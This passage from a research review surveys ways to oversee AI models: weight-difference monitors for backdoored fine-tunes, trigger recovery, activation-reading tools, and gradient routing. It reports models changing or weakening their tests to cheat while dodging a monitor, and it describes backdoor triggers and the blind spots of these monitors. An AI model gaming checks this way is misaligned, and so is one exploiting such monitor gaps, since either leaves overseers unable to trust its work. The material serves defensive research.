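The Sokoban study didn't use an untrained network as a control, but it did test whether the path channels merely copied the board. The current positions of the walls, boxes, targets and agent predicted the channels' activations poorly, with correlations below 0.2. Adding the network's future moves raised the correlation to 0.66 for the box channels. Four other networks trained from different random starts also had path channels. Since Sokoban is hard and the probes could predict box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90 percent accuracy, random features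 are very unlikely to have done as well.

The plan can therefore be read from the path channels, and it controls the network's moves. It isn't near the output. The output layers contain about 0.8 million of the network's weights, but a readout with 135 weights could replace them and choose the same action 77.9 percent of the time.

However, the network's plan is distinct from its goal. Once a bad plan was no longer forced on it, the network usually formed a better one and went back to solving the level. Editing the plan changed what the network did next but left its disposition to put boxes on targets intact. Another group of channels mostly marks where the targets are, which is also distinct from the disposition. The disposition seems to lie in the weights that start paths at targets and connect them to boxes.

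Each step slightly reduces the network's reward, and training produced a preference for shorter paths. Taufeeque and colleagues found no representation of this preference in the activations. The path channels don't record how long a path is, and the network tends to choose the shorter path because it connects to the target first. An overseer who searched the activations for a value attached to short paths would therefore miss the preference.

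Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer, meaning that it has learned to pursue a goal through internal reasoning. They make a good case that it reasons internally, but all the networks they studied had the same goal. To locate the goal, one could take copies of one trained network, train some to push boxes onto targets and others to keep boxes off them, and compare the weights that changed.

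## Overseeing a model through its weight changes

Comparing weights before and after training is also the most practical way to act on the argument about oversight. If fine-tuning has given a model a new aim, the change in its weights should contain some trace of that aim, and an overseer can isolate the change by subtracting the original weights. This would be most useful to people who deploy a model that someone else has fine-tuned, because they often have no access to the training data, and testing will reveal a backdoor only if a tester happens to use its trigger.

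### Watching the directions that changed

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, turned this idea into a monitor. Let W be one of the original model's weight matrices and W′ the same matrix after fine-tuning. The first step is to subtract:

ΔW = W′ − W

Given a list of activations a, the fine-tuned layer's output differs from the original layer's by ΔW a. The second step is to apply singular value decomposition, the technique behind TinyLoRA, to ΔW. With v for each input pattern, u for its output pattern and σ for its strength, this gives

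ΔW a = σ₁(v₁·a)u₁ + σ₂(v₂·a)u₂ + …

Fine-tuning has made the layer add some of u₁ to its output whenever the input contains some of v₁. The leading singular vectors are the strongest patterns. Zhong and Raghunathan keep the 20 strongest output patterns for each of two matrices per transformer block, the last matrix in the attention layer and the last in the MLP.

In the third step, while the model is in use, the monitor computes the cosine similarity between the activations and each of these directions at every token. The lowest and highest values from ordinary conversations set the normal range for each direction. If an input produces a value outside any of these ranges, the monitor raises an alarm and then widens that range to include the value.

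False alarms become rarer as the monitor sees more inputs. If n ordinary inputs arrive in random order, the last one has a 1 in n chance of setting a new maximum along a given direction, and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 blocks has 1,280 directions, so this limit falls below 1 percent after about 256,000 inputs.

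Zhong and Raghunathan tested the monitor on models with a backdoor that makes them comply with harmful requests.

| How the model acquired the backdoor | Triggered responses flagged | False alarms on ordinary chats |
|---|---|---|
| Low-rank adapter, four types of trigger | 100% | 0.20–0.42% |
| Low-rank adapter, multiple triggers | 67% | 0.24% |
| Fine-tuning of all weights, three types of trigger | 93–100% | 0.56–0.60% |
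| Reinforcement learning from poisoned feedback | 99.8% | 0.70% |

They attribute the one low figure to trigger words such as "2024" and "OpenAI", which are common in ordinary chats and so widen the normal range. Other trigger words gave a much better result. The monitor also flagged between 36 and 95 percent of responses about topics that developers had trained three models to forget.

These false alarm rates were measured on harmless inputs to backdoored models, not on models whose fine-tuning was harmless. A harmless fine-tune also has leading directions and could produce unusual activations along them. An alarm means that an input strongly engages something that fine-tuning changed, and someone still has to find out what that is.

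To see what they could learn about ordinary models from the directions, Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through the chat versions of OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each direction, GPT-5.1 summarised the ten conversations with the highest similarity and the ten with the lowest. Emoji appeared in the summaries for 26 of Qwen's directions, but for only one of OLMo's and two of Llama's. Qwen also had a few directions for political content, including Chinese political essays. All three models had directions for writing prompts for the image generator Midjourney.

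The emoji finding held up when Zhong and Raghunathan gave the models 50 prompts that suited emoji. Qwen used them in 50 percent of its replies, OLMo in 26 percent and Llama in 6 percent. But the absence of a direction is weak evidence that a model wasn't trained on something. Political content made up roughly 2 to 4 percent of the examples the researchers sampled from OLMo's public fine-tuning data, yet none of OLMo's directions related to it. This kind of audit also can't find a behaviour that never occurs in the million conversations.

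### Turning a weight change into words

Three studies from November 2026 read weight changes as words instead of looking for conversations that match them. Two of them start from the logit lens, which applies the unembedding matrix E to a direction u as if u were the model's final activations:

scores = E u

The highest scores belong to the tokens that u would make more likely if it reached the output unchanged.

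In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) used this to summarize a weight change on one page. One table lists the tokens that stand out along the strongest directions of change. The other covers the tokens in six sample answers. A script feeds each token's embedding into the model's last MLP, before and after fine-tuning, and lists the five tokens whose scores rose most. For comparison, the page gives figures from clean fine-tunes of the same model.

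GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, then read the page and a short brief on what the fine-tuning was supposed to do, and had to decide whether the fine-tuned model did anything else that mattered for security. The fine-tuned models were versions of Gemma 3 270M that wrote code for web requests. In the main backdoor, a trigger phrase made the code send its request to an address ending in ".invalid" instead of ".test". One page for this backdoor had a row showing that fine-tuning had raised the score of "invalid" where the original model was about to write "test".

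| Fine-tuned models | Flagged |
|---|---|
| Backdoored | 40 of 47 |
| Clean | 7 of 320 |
| Clean, but with ".invalid" addresses in the training answers (two versions) | 2 of 320 and 3 of 320 |
| Backdoored, with the revealing rows removed from the page | 0 of 47 |
| Backdoored, with the same number of other rows removed | 41 of 47 |
| Backdoored, with a brief that allows the change of address | 1 of 47 |

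GPT-6 Astra also described the change correctly in all 40 cases. The last row of the table matters for reading goals from weights because the same weight change is a fault under one brief and a requested feature under another, and no one could tell which from the weights alone.

The clean models trained on answers containing ".invalid" are the most demanding comparison, because the suspicious word was as common in their training as in the backdoored models'. But only 2 of the 736 pages for these clean models contained the word, so Bulut notes that the comparison tests the page more than its reader. The study also included models trained on harmless hidden rules, such as renaming a variable whenever the trigger appeared, though only 16 of these 32 models learned their rule properly.

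A false alarm rate of about 2 percent is low, but backdoors may be much rarer than that. If one fine-tuned model in a thousand had this backdoor, only about 1 in 27 alarms would be genuine.

It is also unclear whether the language model, or even the weights, added much. A simple script that read the same page did almost as well, and the difference was not statistically significant. When Bulut gave GPT-6 Astra a different page, which compared the two models' output probabilities on the six sample tasks, it flagged 46 of the 47. In models trained with low-rank adapters, it found 0 of 48 backdoors from the weights and 41 from the outputs. These adapters changed only the attention layers, which left the second table on the weights page empty. A backdoor that changed one character of the address went unnoticed in all 12 models that had it.

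Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, improved the translation into words. The logit lens treats a direction from the middle of a network as if the remaining layers would leave it alone, which they usually don't. The J-lens estimates what those layers do on average. If a small change to the activations at one layer produces a change J times as large at the last layer, where J is a matrix averaged over many passages of ordinary text, then the scores become

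scores = E J u

Some positions in a text give very noisy estimates of J. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026, *Circuits Updates*) describe the J++ lens, which groups similar activations, computes a separate matrix for each group and mostly discards the groups that produce poor readings.

Petrowitsch and colleagues planted five backdoors in versions of Qwen3.5-4B. The hidden behaviours included giving a fixed reply, working a certain topic into normal answers, complying with harmful requests and taking a negative view of one person. They took the leading directions of the weight change, as Zhong and Raghunathan did, and read them through the J++ lens. In 11 of 12 settings, a word naming the hidden behaviour was among the lens's ten top-ranked tokens. In all 12 settings, the J++ lens ranked that word higher than the logit lens did.

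This measures how good the reading is, but an overseer would have a harder task than Petrowitsch and colleagues, who knew which word to look for. The overseer would have to pick it out from lists of mostly irrelevant tokens for every layer.

Their controls were stricter than those in earlier work. For each backdoor, they trained another model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. Two apparent successes turned out not to be detections. In one, a method for finding triggers ranked the trigger just as high in the control model, where the trigger had no effect. A weight change can therefore show that a model has learned to recognize a phrase without showing that the phrase changes the model's behavior.

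### Recovering a trigger from the weights

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, tried to identify the trigger phrase itself. The models answered simple factual questions correctly even when the user suggested a wrong answer, but they agreed with the user when the prompt contained the trigger.

If fine-tuning taught a model to watch for a token, the matrices that read that token in the early layers should have changed in a way that affects it unusually strongly. Khilar's method therefore measures how strongly the weight change acts on each token in the vocabulary. On its own, this measurement is almost useless. Two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same model gave rankings with a correlation of 0.78, so most of the ranking reflects the original model. The solution is to compare each token's score s with its scores in several clean fine-tunes:

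z = (s − average clean score) / (standard deviation of clean scores)

For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the token with the highest z among 49,152 was "ledger". Across two families of small models, the top token was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors. Khilar fixed the procedure first and tested it on triggers designed afterwards. Some training sets also contained a decoy, a phrase that shared some of the trigger's wording but came with honest answers, and the method failed if it named only the decoy. The method flagged two of six clean fine-tunes, but none when Khilar also corrected for the overall size of each model's weight change.

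This is an unusually clear case of a behaviour that can be detected in a part of the network that doesn't control it. When Khilar restored all the weights that the method examines to their original values, the trigger still worked 97 percent of the time. An overseer who tried to remove the backdoor by restoring those weights would have barely affected it, because although training had left a detectable trace in them, other weights were enough to produce the behaviour.

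Deliberate concealment can defeat all of these checks.

### What subtraction leaves out

The methods described so far all depend on having the earlier model. When Zhong and Raghunathan decomposed the fine-tuned weights without subtracting the earlier model's weights, detection was perfect for some models and close to chance for others. Bulut and Khilar also needed clean fine-tunes of the same original model. A common starting point makes the models' weights comparable, just as shared features make ridge readouts comparable.

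The change also has to be narrow enough to stand out. In three of Bulut's models, the 16 strongest directions typically contained only 15 to 19 percent of the squared size of an MLP matrix's change, even though the fine-tuning covered little besides coding. A developer who turns a pretrained model into a general assistant teaches it many things at once, and one unwanted tendency could easily fall outside the strongest directions. Detection may also be harder in larger models. Khilar cites earlier work in which a weight-based detector of poisoned adapters was perfect on models with 1.5 billion weights but not much better than chance on models with 7 billion. The models in the three November studies had at most about 4 billion.

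The third condition is that the overseer cares only about what the latest stage of training added. In the simplest version of Brown and Young's model of maze agents, an agent that trains on blue diamonds and then on red crosses ends up valuing both equally. Subtracting the first-stage weights from the final weights leaves ½ on red, ½ on cross and nothing on blue or diamond, so an overseer who read only this difference would miss the agent's first goal.

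A developer who kept a copy of the model after each training stage could examine how the weights changed in each one, but this doesn't help with pretraining. Pretraining starts from random weights and trains all of them, so the change is practically the whole model. There is no small trained part to watch, and any aims the model picked up from its pretraining text are somewhere among billions of weights.

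This matters partly because later training may not always write new aims into the weights it changes. Nadaf's results suggested as much, since the directions that produced misaligned answers existed before any training on bad advice. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. This helped an auditor find hidden behaviours, including backdoors and emergent misalignment. But they found that fine-tuning reuses functions the neurons had acquired in pretraining. A weight change may therefore mainly call on functions the model already had, and an overseer would need to understand those functions to interpret the change.

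### Reading activity instead

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026), Jack Lindsey describes the current plans of Anthropic's interpretability team. The team had long aimed to explain neural networks completely by breaking them into understandable parts. It now concentrates on work that could improve safety within about 18 months, partly because models can increasingly reach answers without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write may catch fewer problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models.

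Lindsey favours tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, and Anthropic already uses monitors based on them. He says they aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

One such tool is the natural language autoencoder, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026). It consists of two copies of the model under study. The first turns a list of activations into a written description, and the second tries to reconstruct the activations from the description alone. Reinforcement learning trains both copies to make the reconstruction accurate. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions indicated that the model sometimes believed it was being tested but did not say so.

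This training does not directly reward descriptions for being true. A fluent description could draw heavily on the translator's background knowledge, much as Claude once guessed a network's training data from weights too scrambled for the network to work. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings with independent methods.

Activity-based tools have nearly the opposite strengths and weaknesses from weight comparisons. They could in principle reveal an aim from any stage of training, including pretraining. But they can only reveal what is active on the inputs that someone runs, whereas the weights that implement a backdoor are there even if nobody has found the trigger. Using both seems sensible, though Anthropic's priorities suggest that it expects more from activity-based tools, at least for its own models.

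### Training that confines learning to a chosen part

Designers could try to decide before training where a goal will go, instead of looking for it afterward. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) proposes a simple way to do this. Designers label some of the training examples, and each labelled example adjusts only the weights in a chosen region, whereas in ordinary training every example adjusts every weight.

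Their test with an agent is the closest anyone has come to confining goals in this sense. The agent moved around a grid of 25 squares containing a diamond and a ghost. The designers wanted it to go to diamonds, but they could see which one it had reached only in some episodes, and the agent could tell which squares they could check. An agent trained with ordinary rewards and penalties learned to avoid ghosts that the designers could check and to seek nearby ghosts that they couldn't.

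Cloud and colleagues gave another agent two small networks, called experts, and a third network that set how much each expert contributed. When they could see that the agent had reached a diamond, they trained only the diamond expert on that episode, and likewise for ghosts. They trained the whole agent on all other episodes. After training, they used only the diamond expert. When they could check 5 percent of squares, this agent did about as well as agents trained by other methods with 30 percent.

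So the goal was in a known part, and switching that part changed what the agent pursued. But each expert saw the whole grid and learned separately to navigate it, so each contained both a goal and the skill to pursue it. The argument about oversight assumes that goals are separated from ability, which this method did not do.

Routing a few labelled examples also affects what the agent learns from the unlabelled ones, an effect Cloud and colleagues call absorption. Once the chosen region can handle a certain kind of example, it also helps with unlabelled examples of that kind. This reduces the error on them, which leaves less for the rest of the network to learn.

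A model with two weights shows how much this depends on timing. Suppose the strength of some behaviour is a + b, training pushes it towards 1, and b is the chosen region. Labelled examples adjust only b, while unlabelled ones adjust a and b equally. If the labelled examples come first, b reaches 1, no error remains, and a stays at zero. If they are mixed in at random and make up a fraction p of the total, a grows at 1 − p times the rate of b, and training ends with

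a = (1 − p) / (2 − p)

With 10 percent of examples labelled, a is 0.47, so deleting b would leave almost half of the behaviour. Absorption in real networks must therefore depend on something this model lacks, such as features that form early in the chosen region and that the network reuses for later examples.

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) applied a similar method during pretraining, the stage where weight comparisons are least useful. They trained a model with 254 million weights on Wikipedia, confined what it learned from biology articles to certain attention heads and MLP units, and then set those to zero. At any given level of general knowledge, the model had less knowledge of biology than models trained without the articles labelled as biology, probably because some biology is scattered through other articles. The method needed about 6 percent more computing.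 In tests on smaller models, less of the unwanted knowledge leaked into the other weights as model size increased. However, the method was tested on knowledge rather than goals, and it is much easier to label an article as biology than to label the passages from which a model might acquire a goal.

The most recent version targets reward hacking, which is closer to a goal. Reward hacking is behaviour that earns a high reward in a way the developer didn't intend, such as cheating on a test. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) adds two adapters, "retain" and "forget", to every MLP of a frozen language model. Attempts that an automatic monitor flags as cheating train only the forget adapter, and other attempts train both. Separate exercises that allow no cheating train only the retain adapter. After training, the developer deletes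 the forget adapter.

In the main experiment, Qwen3-8B solved arithmetic puzzles in code and also returned the test that checked its solution, so it could cheat by changing the test. The monitor detected only tests that always passed. When Ward and colleagues used the monitor to penalise cheating, the model stopped using such tests and instead removed one of the test's conditions in about 26 percent of attempts, which the monitor could not detect. With routing, the model cheated in up to 38 percent of attempts during training, but almost never after the researchers deleted the forget adapter. Its solve rate on a version of the puzzles that made cheating impossible was also about 16 percentage points higher than before training.

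In this experiment, the model did hardly any cheating that the monitor missed, because it could already earn full reward with the kind of cheating that the monitor recognised. So the result doesn't show that the forget adapter absorbed undetected cheating. Undetected cheating occurred in some of Ward and colleagues' smaller experiments, and routing reduced it there too, but they consider their evidence for absorption weak.

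They also trained Qwen3-32B on recordings of other models' coding work. Half of the recordings contained cheating, and only a fifth of those were labeled. When instructed to cheat, the model did so on none of 99 tasks, compared with about 80 percent after the same training without routing. Each method had only one training run, and most methods produced little cheating without those instructions. The original model had cheated on about 30 percent of the tasks when told to, so part of the tendency was in the frozen weights, which deleting an adapter doesn't change. The retain adapter must have learned to counteract it.

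Designers can therefore make part of premise 4 true, because they can know which part of the network holds a certain kind of learned behaviour. Ward and colleagues' adapters, however, run through every block and are not near the output. Someone also has to label examples of the behaviour during training. Useful skills can end up in the part the designers delete, and Ward and colleagues' method often did worse on the intended task than penalties did.

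Labels can't separate two goals that lead to the same behaviour in training. In CoinRun's original levels, the agent reached the coin and the end wall together every time, so labelling those episodes could not have trained one part of the network to pursue the coin and another to pursue the wall.
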